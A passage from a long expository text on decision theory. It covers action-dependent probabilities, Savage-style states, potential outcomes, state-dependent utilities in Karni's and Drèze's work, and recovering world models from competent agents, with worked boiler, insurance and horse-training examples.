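where pᵢ = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ and qⱼ = Σᵢ rᵢⱼ. These are the *marginal* probabilities, found by adding up the rows and columns of the joint distribution r. The split is possible because xᵢ doesn't depend on j and yⱼ doesn't depend on i.

In Sunehag and Hutter's Proposition 18, a rational decision maker choosing between actions a₁ and a₂ has a probability distribution for each, Pr(· | a₁) and Pr(· | a₂). Let pᵢ and qᵢ be the probabilities of outcome i under a₁ and a₂. She prefers a₁ with bet x to a₂ with bet y if Σ pᵢxᵢ > Σ qᵢyᵢ, and has the opposite preference if the inequality is reversed.

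### Correlation makes no difference

The owner might think that the two outcomes in a pair are connected, since a boiler with a cracked heat exchanger will probably fail with or without a service. Her view of this connection affects r but not her decision. Here are two joint distributions that both give a breakdown a probability of 0.05 with a service and 0.20 without:

| With a service / without | Payoff | Independent | As correlated as possible |
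|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown / breakdown | −60 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Breakdown / none | −1,060 | 0.04 | 0 |
| None / breakdown | 940 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| None / none | −60 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

If the outcomes are independent, the expected value is −0.6 − 42.4 + 178.6 − 45.6 = 90. If they are as correlated as possible, it is −3 + 0 + 141 − 48 = 90. Both equal the difference between −110 and −200.

The two distributions imply different things about what a service does. In the correlated case, any serviced boiler that fails would have failed anyway, so the service never causes a breakdown. In the independent case, only a fifth of the serviced boilers that fail would have failed without the service. This difference would matter a lot to an owner who wanted to sue the mechanic, but it doesn't help her decide whether to call him.

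### A gap in the published proof

Sunehag and Hutter prove the result one action at a time, rather than deriving it from the joint distribution. They first consider only choices between servicing the boiler with some bet x and leaving it alone with nothing at stake. The passive theorem then gives p. Next they consider choices between leaving it alone with some bet y and servicing it with nothing at stake, and the theorem gives q. They conclude that p and q together explain all her choices.

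This leaves out a step, because it doesn't show that a dollar counts the same under both actions. Each use of the theorem determines her probabilities only up to a common factor, which we set by making them sum to 1. An owner might count every dollar double if she services the boiler, so that she services it only when 2 Σ pᵢxᵢ > Σ qⱼyⱼ. When nothing is at stake under one of the actions, the doubling has no effect, so the proof gives the same p and q as before. But she leaves the boiler alone, because 2 × (−110) is less than −200.

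The sure-gain condition, applied to pairs, rules out her preferences. She would rather service the boiler and receive $3 for certain than leave it alone and receive $4 for certain, because she counts the $3 as $6. The corresponding bet on pairs pays 3 − 4 = −1 for every i and j, so she has accepted a sure loss. The derivation from r avoids this problem because the rᵢⱼ sum to 1, so both sets of marginals do too.

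The proof also relies on Sunehag and Hutter's remark that she prefers a₁ with x to a₂ with y if she prefers a₁ with x − y to a₂ with the zero bet. This is correct only if x − y is the bet on pairs. It is easy to misread x − y as subtraction outcome by outcome, which would attach the bet (−60, −60) to servicing and nothing to leaving the boiler alone, and would bring back the dominance argument.

### The outcome that nobody sees

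Nobody can settle the bet on pairs, because the owner will see how the boiler does either with a service or without one, but not both.

But she never actually makes this bet. If she services the boiler she receives xᵢ, and otherwise she receives yⱼ. The difference is only a way of stating conditions on her choices, and we can state them without it:

| Condition on pairs | What it means for her choices |
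|---|---|
| Completeness | She can compare servicing with any bet x and leaving alone with any bet y. |
| Symmetry | If servicing with x is at least as good as leaving alone with y, then leaving alone with −y is at least as good as servicing with −x. |
| Combination | If servicing with x is at least as good as leaving alone with y, and the same is true of x′ and y′, then it is true of λx + γx′ and λy + γy′. |
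| Sure gains | Servicing with x is at least as good as leaving alone with y if the lowest payoff in x is no smaller than the highest in y. It is not at least as good if every payoff in x is below every payoff in y. |

Every entry on the right concerns options she could really face, and she sees only the outcome of the action she takes. These conditions are enough for the theorem. The pairs (x, y) for which she would service the boiler form a half-space, as the accepted bets did in the passive case, and the direction of its edge gives p and q. She doesn't need a view on stranger bets, such as one that pays $1 only if the boiler would break down either way. Without such bets, her choices don't determine r, but her decision doesn't depend on it.

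The last row of the table replaces the kind of dominance that failed. It compares every payoff of one option with every payoff of the other, instead of going outcome by outcome. It doesn't favor either option for the boiler, because the payoffs overlap. A serviced boiler that works costs her $60, less than the $1,000 she would pay if an unserviced one broke down.

Symmetry and combination are harder to accept. As in the passive case, they require payoffs on a scale where doubling the number doubles the value. Here the conditions also require her to care about an action only for what it pays. If x and y both pay $100 for certain, she must be indifferent between the two actions. If she dislikes waiting at home for the mechanic, the payoffs must already include that nuisance.

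### More than two actions

The owner might also consider replacing the boiler. Suppose we apply the theorem to each pair of actions separately, and her choices imply that a serviced boiler has a 0.05 probability of breaking down when the alternative is leaving it alone, but 0.10 when the alternative is replacing it. Servicing is then worth −110 in the first comparison and −160 in the second. She would be indifferent between servicing the boiler and leaving it alone if leaving it alone meant a certain loss of $110, and between servicing and replacing it if replacing it meant a certain loss of $160. Since she is indifferent between actions whose losses are certain and equal, transitivity would make her indifferent between losing $110 and losing $160, but she prefers the smaller loss. If we require transitivity, each action has one distribution that applies in every comparison.

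Sunehag and Hutter state the general rule in their 2015 paper. The agent still maximises expected value, but in a reactive environment the probability of outcome i also depends on the action, so it has a second index for the action.

The options in the horse race differed only in their payoffs, but options can also differ only in their probabilities. *Making decisions* describes a police dispatcher with one patrol who knows that robbers will strike at one of two places. Catching them is worth 1 and missing them is worth 0, so every order comes with the same bet, and under a single probability distribution all the orders would be equally good. But the robbers are listening to the police radio. If she sends the patrol to either place, they go to the other, and the probability of catching them is zero. If she tells the patrol to choose by tossing a coin, the probability is 1/2.

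### States that describe what every action would do

We can also keep Savage's single distribution and redefine the states. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's definition of a state as a description so complete that, if it were true and known, the consequences of every action would be known. Such a state specifies what would happen under each action, so formally it is a function from actions to consequences. Schipper traces the construction to the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who attribute it to Jeffrey.

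The boiler has four such states:

| Action | Breaks either way | Breaks only if serviced | Breaks only if left alone | Never breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service | −1,060 | −1,060 | −60 | −60 |
| Leave alone | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | 0 |

The states are the four pairs (i, j) from before, with probabilities rᵢⱼ. Leaving the boiler alone no longer dominates, because servicing is $940 better in the third column. Savage's formula with either of the joint distributions above gives −110 for servicing and −200 for leaving the boiler alone. Using these larger states is therefore equivalent to the two-environment construction, but it describes a single world in more detail instead of two worlds.

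The states are also independent of the acts, as Savage requires, at least in the causal sense. Servicing the boiler affects whether it breaks down, but not whether it is the sort of boiler that breaks down only if left alone. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, holds that Savage's theory gives the right answers if we choose states that the acts don't causally influence. Joyce (2009) adds that it often doesn't matter whether we require causal or statistical independence, because an act is usually evidence about an outcome only to the extent that it helps to cause or prevent it.

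With m outcomes and k actions there are mᵏ states, and a distribution over them has mᵏ − 1 free numbers. The decision maker's choices between options fix only m − 1 numbers for each action, or k(m − 1) in total. For the boiler, they fix two of the three numbers. In a race with three horses and ten ways to train, there would be 59,049 states, and choices would fix only 20 numbers. We could fill in the rest by assuming that the outcomes under different actions are independent, or in countless other ways, without changing any choice between the options.

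### Potential outcomes

Statisticians use the same construction to study the effects of treatments. In the *potential outcomes* framework, which Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 and Donald Rubin developed in the 1970s, each patient has one outcome that would follow treatment and another that would follow no treatment. A researcher sees only one of the two, which Paul Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference.

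Suppose a heating company takes 2,000 similar boilers and services half of them, chosen at random. During the winter, 50 of the serviced boilers and 200 of the others break down. The company can estimate p₁ as 0.05 and q₁ as 0.20, and conclude that a service lowers the probability of a breakdown by 0.15 on average. But it can't tell how many boilers the service saved. The service may have saved 15% and harmed none, or saved 20% and broken another 5% that would have been fine. Both possibilities fit the data, and a larger trial wouldn't distinguish between them.

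The statistician estimates frequencies in a population, whereas Sunehag and Hutter infer one person's beliefs from her choices. Both face the same limit because an average difference depends only on the marginals, and the evidence concerns one action at a time.

### Objections to the larger states

The conditionals that describe the states have to be about what *would* happen. They can't be the *material conditionals* of elementary logic, which are true whenever their first part is false. If she leaves the boiler alone, the material conditionals "if she services the boiler, it breaks down" and "if she services the boiler, it doesn't break down" are both true. Several states would then be true at once, although states are supposed to exclude each other.

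Jeffrey suggested treating one of Savage's acts as a conjunction of material conditionals, such as "if the egg is good, I get a six-egg omelet, and if it's rotten, I get none". Joyce raised a related objection to this. He says it can't be correct, because if the egg is good, getting the omelet makes the whole conjunction true, whatever outcome the other conditional gives for a rotten egg. One performance would therefore make many different acts true. In *Overlapping acts*, a post on his philosophy blog, Schwarz says he doesn't see why this shows Jeffrey's idea to be wrong. In any case, the objection is to acts built from conditionals, and it doesn't rule out larger states if their conditionals are of the right kind.

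Even then, there may be no fact about what would have happened. If chance alone determines whether a spark ignites the gas, "it would have broken down" may be neither true nor false. The usual remedy is to let a state specify the chance of each outcome under each action. The statistician Frank Anscombe and the game theorist Robert Aumann made this possible in 1963 by allowing an act to lead to a lottery in each state.

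A more serious problem is that Savage's theorem requires a person to have preferences over every function from states to consequences, including absurd ones. In a letter to Savage, Aumann complained about acts such as getting sunshine if it rains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such acts are hard to avoid in Savage's theory because he wants consequences described in enough detail that their value doesn't depend on the state. "Drinking lemonade" must become "drinking lemonade in hot weather", and then some act must have that consequence even when the weather is cold.

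Larger states make the absurdity explicit. In Schipper's example, an investor may or may not own a firm and will end up with $100 or $0. There are four states and 2⁴ = 16 functions from states to consequences. In one state both actions lead to $0, which rules out any function that assigns $100 to that state. In another, both actions lead to $100, which rules out any function that assigns $0 to it. This leaves four coherent acts. Every constant act is incoherent, which is awkward because decision theorists use constant acts to measure how much people value consequences.

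Schipper considers three replies and finds each unsatisfactory. The first is to drop the states in which some consequence is out of reach. For the boiler, this means dropping "breaks either way" and "never breaks", which have a combined probability of 0.85 in the correlated case. The second is to keep all the states but consider only coherent acts. We then learn nothing from the owner's choices about the states in which every action leads to the same consequence. Expected utility doesn't require this information, but some rules that use several distributions do. The third is to accept incoherent acts, on the grounds that people do sign contradictory contracts and end up in court over them. But it is unclear how to offer someone a choice between such acts, or what her answer would mean. Gaifman and Liu (2015) try to repair Savage's theory instead, and in *Context-Dependent Utilities* they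 propose a way round the problem of constant acts.

Sunehag and Hutter avoid much of this difficulty because their payoffs are amounts of reward attached to outcomes. For example, a bet that pays $1,000 if the boiler breaks down involves no contradiction, since it is an insurance policy.

Another worry is that a larger set of states makes the theory too easy to defend. Schipper shows this with Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which contains 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win $100 on "red" than on "green", but would also rather win it on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". The first choice implies that red is more likely than green and the second implies the reverse, so no probabilities for the three colours fit both choices. If each state instead specifies what each of the four bets pays, there are 2⁴ = 16 states. Suppose someone thinks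 there are 30 balls of each colour but suspects the experimenter of hiding one extra ball. If that ball is drawn, the bets on "red" and on "green or blue" pay and the other two don't. "Red" is then worth about $34 and "green" $33, while "green or blue" is worth $67 and "red or blue" $66, so both of the common choices maximise expected value.

Some writers have also claimed that choices reveal almost nothing about larger states. They say we can observe only whether the investor prefers to own the firm. Schipper replies that the investor could choose among all four coherent acts, which allows six pairwise comparisons. Two of these acts are owning the firm and not owning it. The other two are contracts, one that makes her the owner exactly when owning is better and one that makes her the owner exactly when owning is worse.

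Nobody could carry out such a contract without knowing the state in advance, but sometimes a test can reveal it. Suppose an engineer offers to inspect the boiler and tell the owner whether a service would prevent a breakdown, so that she pays for a service only when it would. In the correlated case, her expected loss falls from $110 to 0.15 × 60 + 0.05 × 1,000 = $59, so the inspection is worth $51 to her. In the independent case, it falls to 0.19 × 60 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $21.40, so the inspection is worth $88.60. We can therefore tell which belief she holds from the most she would pay for the inspection, though not from her choice between servicing the boiler and leaving it alone.

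## Inferring beliefs about the effects of actions when utilities are unknown

The boiler owner's choices revealed her probabilities because her payoffs were in units that were worth the same to her whether or not the boiler broke down. Often the outcome also changes what money is worth. An observer who doesn't know by how much can work out only the product of her probability and her utility, and many different beliefs fit the same product.

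### A bet on a husband's recovery

*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) adapts an example from the letters between Aumann and Savage. A man is completely paralysed, and his wife thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Extra money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could enjoy it together.

Suppose a dollar would be worth three times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't. If she pays q dollars for a ticket that pays $1 on his recovery, she gains 1 − q if he recovers and loses q if he doesn't. With a credence of 0.1 in his recovery, she values the ticket at 0.1 × 3 × (1 − q) − 0.9 × q, which is zero at q = 0.25. She will pay up to 25 cents, so an observer who assumed that a dollar is always worth the same to her would infer a credence of 0.25.

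Economists call such a utility *state-dependent*. Savage's theory assumes that utility doesn't depend on the state. According to Tsakas, Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious but was willing to live with it "until something better comes along".

A person's choices sometimes reveal that the value of money to him depends on which event occurs. *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1991) describes a buyer of life insurance who is more cautious about money his heirs will receive than about money he will spend himself. If he is alive, r dollars are worth r to him, but if he is dead they are worth √r. Let F be an event with probability 1/20 that can happen only if he lives, and G an event with probability 1/3 that can happen only if he dies. He would rather bet on F when the prize is $100, since 100/20 = 5 is more than √100/3 = 10/3, but on G when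 the prize is $25, since 25/20 = 1.25 is less than √25/3 = 5/3. His choice of event depends on the size of the prize, which violates one of Savage's axioms. The wife's choices do not reveal this kind of dependence, because her husband's recovery multiplies the value of every dollar by the same factor.

### Two people who bet alike

Ann and Bea may each stay healthy or fall ill this year. Ann thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, and r dollars are worth r to her in either case. Bea gives herself a 0.75 chance of staying healthy. To her, r dollars are worth r/1.5 if she is healthy and r/0.5 if she is ill and has to pay for help.

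| | Healthy | Ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: probability × value of $1 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Bea: probability × value of $1 | 0.75 × 1/1.5 = 0.5 | 0.25 × 1/0.5 = 0.5 |

Both women value a bet that pays b₁ in health and b₂ in illness at 0.5b₁ + 0.5b₂. They would buy the same insurance at the same prices, and we could not distinguish them by any choice between bets.

Karni gives a general way to construct new probabilities and utilities that imply the same choices as the old ones. For each outcome θ, we choose any positive number γ(θ), divide the utility of every payoff in that outcome by γ(θ), and multiply the outcome's probability by γ(θ). We then rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1. With γ = (1.5, 0.5), this turns Ann's probabilities and utilities into Bea's. Other choices of γ would give any pair of probabilities above zero.

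Karni (2007) proves in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs* that watching people react to news doesn't help either. Suppose each woman gets a test result that is twice as likely in someone who will fall ill. Ann's probabilities change to 1/3 and 2/3, and Bea's to 0.6 and 0.4. Bea's products are now 0.6/1.5 = 0.4 and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which are in the same ratio as Ann's, so they still make the same bets.

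Some theorists reply that the probabilities are only a convenient way to describe choices and needn't match anything in the person's head. Karni and Schmeidler propose one such convention, counting an extra dollar at the wife's present wealth as worth the same in every outcome. Her probability of recovery would then be 0.25. This number helps predict small investments, because a risk-averse person buys at least a little of a risky asset exactly when its expected gain over a safe one is positive at these probabilities. But the number changes as the wife gets richer, and Karni and Schmeidler don't claim that it measures her belief. Tsakas points out that people often want to know the belief itself. An investor who consults a property expert wants to know what the expert thinks will happen to prices, whatever the expert would do with her own money.

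### A second action tells them apart

Now suppose both women can take up exercise, and assume for now that it takes no effort. Ann believes it would raise her chance of staying healthy from 0.5 to 0.8. For Bea's bets to match Ann's when both exercise, Bea's products must be in the ratio 0.8 to 0.2. Her probabilities must then be in the ratio 0.8 × 1.5 to 0.2 × 0.5, or 1.2 to 0.1, so they are about 0.923 and 0.077.

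So far they still bet alike, whether both exercise or neither does. Next, offer each of them a payment that doesn't depend on her health, and let her choose whether to exercise:

| Payment in either outcome | Ann, no exercise | Ann, exercise | Bea, no exercise | Bea, exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.9 |
| $200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 153.8 |

Ann doesn't mind whether she exercises, because the payment is worth the same to her either way. Bea would rather not, because the money is worth less to her if she is healthy, and exercise makes it more likely that she will be healthy when she receives it.

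It may seem perverse of Bea to avoid exercise so that she can be ill with money. If she also disliked being ill for its own sake, or enjoyed exercise, that would add only a fixed amount to the value of exercising. An extra 23.1 would make her indifferent at $100, like Ann, but at $200 she would still prefer not to exercise, while Ann would still be indifferent.

The difference matters to an insurer. An insurer who mistook Bea for Ann would expect even the smallest bonus to get her to exercise, but the Bea in the table would require $30 on top of the $100. Karni works out a similar insurance problem, in which the insurer knows the client's current preferences and updates them correctly by Bayes' rule, but is wrong about her prior beliefs. As a result, the contract doesn't give her the intended incentive.

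This method assumes that an action can add to or subtract from a person's well-being but can't multiply it. If exercise made everything in life worth 1.3 times as much to Bea, her choices would match Ann's exactly. The published proof for two environments left a similar gap, because it didn't rule out an owner who would value every dollar twice as much if she serviced her boiler. Karni's 2007 paper starts from a representation that allows such multiplication and whose probabilities aren't unique. He needed a way to tell from choices alone that an action changes well-being only by a fixed amount.

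### Planning for a test result

In a 2008 working paper, Karni infers a decision maker's beliefs about the effects of her actions, without knowing her utilities, by having her plan for information that arrives before she acts. He published the paper in 2011 as *A theory of Bayesian decision making with action-dependent subjective probabilities*.

One of Karni's examples is a person waiting for the result of a cholesterol test. Her diet and exercise are the actions, her later health is the outcome, and the financial terms of an insurance policy are a bet on that outcome. Each possible test result is a *signal*, and he adds one more possibility, o, for when no new information arrives. A *strategy* assigns an action and a bet to every signal, such as "if my cholesterol is high, exercise and buy the large policy; otherwise, do neither". The theory starts from how she ranks all such strategies.

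Let us put numbers on this. Money is in thousands of dollars, and being ill is as bad for her as losing 50. Exercise costs her the equivalent of 4 in effort. If her cholesterol is low, exercise reduces her chance of illness from 0.10 to 0.05, and if it is high, from 0.50 to 0.20. The advantage of exercising is then the reduction in the chance of illness, times what she would lose by falling ill, minus 4:

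| Insurance payout if ill | Advantage of exercise, low cholesterol | Advantage of exercise, high cholesterol |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | 11 |
| 50 | −4 | −4 |
| 80 | −5.5 | −13 |

With no insurance, she exercises only if the test shows high cholesterol. With a payout of 50, she is equally well off in sickness and in health, so she doesn't care how likely each is. The test result then has no effect on how strongly she prefers one action to the other, though it does at any other payout.

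Karni calls a bet of this kind a *constant-utility bet*. An observer can find it without knowing her beliefs or utilities, by looking for the payout at which the test result stops mattering. To measure how strongly she prefers one action to another, he looks for a change elsewhere in the strategy that exactly offsets the difference. For a constant-utility bet, if switching from action a′ to a matters exactly as much to her as switching from a‴ to a″ after one signal, the same must be true after every other signal. The definition also requires that no other bet be exactly as good as this one under every action and signal.

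Finding several of a person's constant-utility bets solves the problem of Ann and Bea. If (0, 50) and (10, 60) are both constant-utility bets for her, an extra 10 is worth the same to her whether she is healthy or ill. If the second bet is (10, 55) instead, an extra 5 when she is ill is worth as much as an extra 10 when she is healthy, so money is worth twice as much to her when she is ill. Once we know this, we can infer her probabilities from her other bets.

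The usual theories assume that a fixed sum of money is a constant-utility bet. In Karni's theory, we can test this by offering the agent the same payment in every outcome and seeing whether the signal still affects her preference between actions.

### The seven axioms and the representation

Karni places seven conditions on her ranking of strategies:

- *A.1, weak order*: she can compare any two strategies, and her ranking is transitive.
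- *A.2, continuity*: her ranking doesn't jump when a strategy changes only slightly.
- *A.3, coordinate independence*: if two strategies prescribe the same action and bet after some signal, she ranks them by what they prescribe after the others.
- *A.4, independent betting preferences*: how much one gain in money matters compared with another, in a given outcome, doesn't depend on her action or on the signal.
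- *A.5, belief consistency*: for a given action, she is indifferent between two bets when no information arrives exactly when she is indifferent between committing to one or the other whatever the signal turns out to be.
- *A.6, trade-off independence*: when two strategies use the same constant-utility bet after some signal, replacing it in both with another constant-utility bet doesn't change which she prefers.
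- *A.7, conditional monotonicity*: her ranking of actions paired with constant-utility bets is the same after every signal.

A.5 links her beliefs before and after the test, since information she can't use shouldn't change which bets she likes. A.6 and A.7 ensure that the cost of an action doesn't depend on the signal or on how well off she is.

If there are enough constant-utility bets, a ranking meets these conditions exactly when she values a strategy at

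Σₓ μ(x) [ Σ_θ π(θ | x, a) u(b(θ), θ) + v(a) ],

where a and b are the action and bet that the strategy assigns to signal x. Here μ(x) is her probability of receiving the signal x, and π(θ | x, a) is her probability of the outcome θ after that signal if she takes action a. The utility u depends on the outcome as well as the money, and v(a) is the direct effect of the action on her well-being, −4 for exercise in the example. μ(x) doesn't depend on the action because the signal comes first.

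Suppose that the two test results are equally likely and she has no insurance. With the test, she can exercise only if her cholesterol is high, which is worth 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × (−14) = −9.5. Without the test, her chance of illness is 0.30 if she doesn't exercise and 0.125 if she does. Exercising is then the better choice and is worth −6.25 − 4 = −10.25, so she should pay up to the difference of 0.75, or $750, for the test. Karni shows that information is worth nothing to her if she can choose only among constant-utility bets.

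### When the probabilities are unique

Bea's values under each action were Ann's divided by the average of γ at Ann's probabilities. This average was 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 without exercise and 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.3 with it, and the difference between the two gave Bea away. Karni's Theorem 6 turns this into a general condition. Her probabilities are unique if, for every way of rescaling them, there is some signal after which the average of γ differs between two actions. (The algebra in the working paper also divides v(a) by this average, which doesn't follow from the rescaling. The conclusion survives, because no fixed cost can make up for a difference in scale, as the payments of $100 and $200 showed.)

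Karni adds that for this to hold, her actions must be able to change the probability of every outcome. An example from Baccelli shows that this isn't enough when there are three outcomes. We can restate it using a drug that makes improvement and deterioration more likely by the same amount. One patient thinks the chances of improving, staying the same and getting worse are (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) on a weak dose and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) on a strong one, and money is worth the same to her in every outcome. Another patient's probabilities are (0.05, 0.8, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.4, 0.45), and r dollars are worth 2r, r and 2r/3 to her in the three outcomes. On either dose, multiplying each outcome's probability by the value of money in that outcome gives the same products for both patients. The average of γ = (0.5, 1, 1.5) is 1 on both doses, so their choices between doses match as well.

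Baccelli uses the example against a claim by Drèze and the economist Aldo Rustichini that beliefs can be identified whenever the agent can influence every outcome. They also gave a stricter, correct condition, which requires that the agent can bring about as many linearly independent distributions as there are outcomes. The drug example does not meet this condition because every distribution the drug can produce gives improvement and deterioration equal chances.

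Signals can supply the missing variation. Suppose a genetic test shows whom the strong dose will help. The first patient's probabilities on the strong dose are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) after a favourable result and (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) after an unfavourable one. The results are equally likely, so the average is still (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). Neither result changes the probabilities on the weak dose. After a favourable result, the average of γ on the strong dose is 0.25 + 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.8. The second patient would value a certain $100 at 125 on the strong dose and 100 on the weak one, while the first would be indifferent between the doses. This argument requires that the test change the patients' beliefs but not what money is worth to them in each outcome. That requirement is part of what Karni means by a Bayesian decision maker.

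The theorem also needs a rich supply of options:

- There must be at least two possible signals besides o, and each must matter to some choice.
- The actions must form a continuum, such as hours of exercise a week.
- Before any news arrives, she must regard every outcome as possible whatever she does.
- For every signal, action and bet, there must be a constant-utility bet that she considers exactly as good.

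The last requirement is the most restrictive. Constant-utility bets may not exist, as when no sum of money would leave the wife of the paralysed man as well off as his recovery would. An observer would also have to learn how she ranks a great many strategies, most of which nobody will ever offer her.

### Drèze's early lottery

Drèze's theory, first presented in 1961 and developed in 1987, infers a person's influence without observing any actions. It starts from the framework of Anscombe and Aumann, in which a random device may decide which bet the person receives. They assume she doesn't care whether the device operates before or after the true state becomes known. As *Espérance morale avec risque moral* explains, Drèze weakens this assumption by letting her strictly prefer an early result but not a late one.

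The reason is that an early result leaves her time to act on it. The manager from earlier can put in a word for a colleague's employee and move his chance of promotion anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4. A coin toss decides whether she receives a ticket that pays $100 if he is promoted or one that pays $100 if he isn't. If she sees the coin first, she can raise her ticket's chance of paying to 3/4, so either ticket is worth $75. If the toss comes after the promotion decision, she has an even chance of getting each ticket whatever she does, so she can expect only $50. She should therefore pay up to $25 to have the coin tossed early. In general, the early toss is worth $50 times the width of the range of probabilities she can bring about, which is 1/2 here, so it is worth nothing to someone with no influence.

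In Drèze's representation, the agent has a set of probability distributions and values each bet at its highest expected utility across the set. This explains how the manager can value each of the two tickets at $75 even though exactly one of them will pay $100.

Drèze's observer never sees what the agent does, but he needs lotteries with known probabilities that she can't influence. Karni uses no known probabilities, but his observer must see which action goes with which bet. Drèze also assumes that exerting influence doesn't lower the agent's utility. That may be true of a word to a colleague, but in most of the economics of moral hazard the agent's effort lowers her utility and is hidden, so neither theory fits the standard case exactly.

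### Objections and later work

Baccelli makes the more philosophical objection that, even when the method works, it finds only what the agent believes will happen given each thing she might do. These beliefs combine her views about the world with her views about her own influence over it, so an observer who wants only the former faces a new identification problem. The objection is fair for the investor who consults an expert. It has less force if the aim is to explain or advise the agent's own choice of action, because that choice depends on the very probabilities the method finds. In another paper, Baccelli argues that the problem of state-dependent utility can be solved even for a person with no influence over the outcome.

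*Bayesian decision theory with action-dependent probabilities and risk attitudes* (Karni, 2013) lets actions change a person's attitude to risk as well. This is necessary when an action costs money. Someone who spends $5,000 on a gym and a trainer has less left to live on and may become more cautious about every bet. A fixed v(a) can't capture that change in caution.

Tsakas offers a way to measure the wife's belief without requiring her to do anything about her husband's illness. Suppose he is in a drug trial, without knowing it, and is equally likely to receive the drug or a placebo. The experimenter asks his wife to bet on whether he had the placebo, rather than on whether he recovers, first supposing that he recovers and then supposing that he doesn't. The experimenter calls off each bet if its supposition turns out to be false, so her husband's health is the same whether she wins or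 loses, and a dollar is worth the same to her either way.

Say her answers are 0.25 if he recovers and 0.5625 if he doesn't. Let R be her overall probability that he recovers in the trial. Since the placebo has probability 0.5,

0.25R + 0.5625(1 − R) = 0.5,

so R = 0.2. By Bayes' rule, her probability that he recovers on the placebo is 0.25 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.1. This is also her probability that he recovers if there is no trial, since a placebo does nothing for a man who doesn't know he is taking it.

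If there is no trial, the experimenter can tell her that a doctor predicts recovery but has a 50% chance of being a charlatan, and ask her to bet on whether he is one instead. The method works only if she expects the drug, or a genuine doctor's opinion, to make a difference. It also assumes that once she knows how the patient is, she doesn't care which treatment he had. Tsakas argues that this assumption is easier to defend than Savage's, because the experimenter can choose the side question to suit the case.

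### Reading probabilities from a competent agent

All these methods start from what a person prefers, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) starts from what an agent can do. It shows that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, an observer can work out from its choices how its environment responds to its actions. The observer sets the goals, so they don't have to infer the agent's utilities.

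Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states, which the agent can always observe. The next state depends only on the present state and the action, with probabilities that stay fixed, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. For every goal of up to n steps, they assume that the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy. They don't assume that its preferences obey any axioms.

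To see how the method works, suppose that galloping a fit horse leaves it lame with probability 0.3, and that a lame horse recovers with rest. The observer gives the trainer a choice between two ways to succeed:

1. Gallop in the opening week. Then, in ten later gallops, each starting with a fit horse, have it go lame at most k times.
2. Rest in the opening week. Then, in ten such gallops, have it go lame more than k times.

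The opening week doesn't count towards the ten gallops and only shows which way the trainer has chosen. With k = 2, the first way succeeds with probability 0.38 and the second with 0.62, so the best trainer rests. With k = 3, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, so the best trainer gallops. The observer raises k from zero, sees the trainer switch to galloping at k = 3, and divides 3 by ten to get an estimate of 0.3. The threshold k serves the same purpose as the ticket price did when we measured the bettor's probabilities.

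A less competent trainer may switch at the wrong point. With δ = 0.4, he can already gallop at k = 2, because 0.38 is more than 0.6 times 0.62, and the estimate would then be 0.2. But he can't gallop at k = 1 or rest at k = 3 without falling below the required standard. In general, if P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A goal of ten gallops has n = 21 steps, because each gallop requires getting the horse fit and then seeing the result. For a perfect trainer, the error is at most √(0.42/20) ≈ 0.14, or about 0.014 with a thousand gallops. Even an agent that usually fails must have encoded accurate probabilities if it meets the standard for long enough goals. The error can still be large relative to a very small probability, so the agent needn't have learned about rare events.

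The result doesn't hold for agents that care only about the next step. The trainer needs to know only which action is most likely to produce a fit horse next week. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices of this kind place no limits on any single transition probability. The bettor's one-step choices were more informative because the observer could vary her payoffs, whereas each of these goals is either achieved or missed.

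They tested a simplified version of the method on artificial agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on more experience could handle longer goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the estimates. The average error was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals.

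Richens and colleagues contrast their theorem with results like Savage's. One can often find probabilities and utilities that fit even an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. Their method recovers the environment's actual probabilities, because an agent couldn't meet their standard of competence unless its choices reflected those probabilities. If we assume instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, even if the model is wrong.

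The theorem shows that the policy contains this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It also covers only environments that the agent can observe completely. Richens and colleagues do not establish what an agent would have to learn about hidden facts, such as a hairline fracture that a horse's trainer usually can't see.

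## Two readings of the probability of an outcome given an action

A horse with a hairline fracture may move stiffly, and its trainer may rest it without knowing about the fracture. Rested horses could then go lame more often than galloped ones, even if rest never harms a horse. A bettor who hears that a trainer has rested a horse should think it more likely to go lame. But the trainer would be wrong to gallop the horse in the hope of protecting it.

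"The probability that the horse goes lame, given that it rests" can therefore mean how confident a person should be, once she learns that the horse is resting, that it will go lame. It can also mean how confident she should be that resting the horse would lead to its going lame. These are equal for the boiler owner, because she learns nothing about the state of her boiler from deciding to book a service. They can differ when a *common cause*, such as the fracture, influences both the action and the outcome.

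*Evidential decision theory* weights each outcome by how likely one would consider it after learning that one takes the action, while *causal decision theory* weights each outcome by how likely the action is to lead to it.

### The smoking gene

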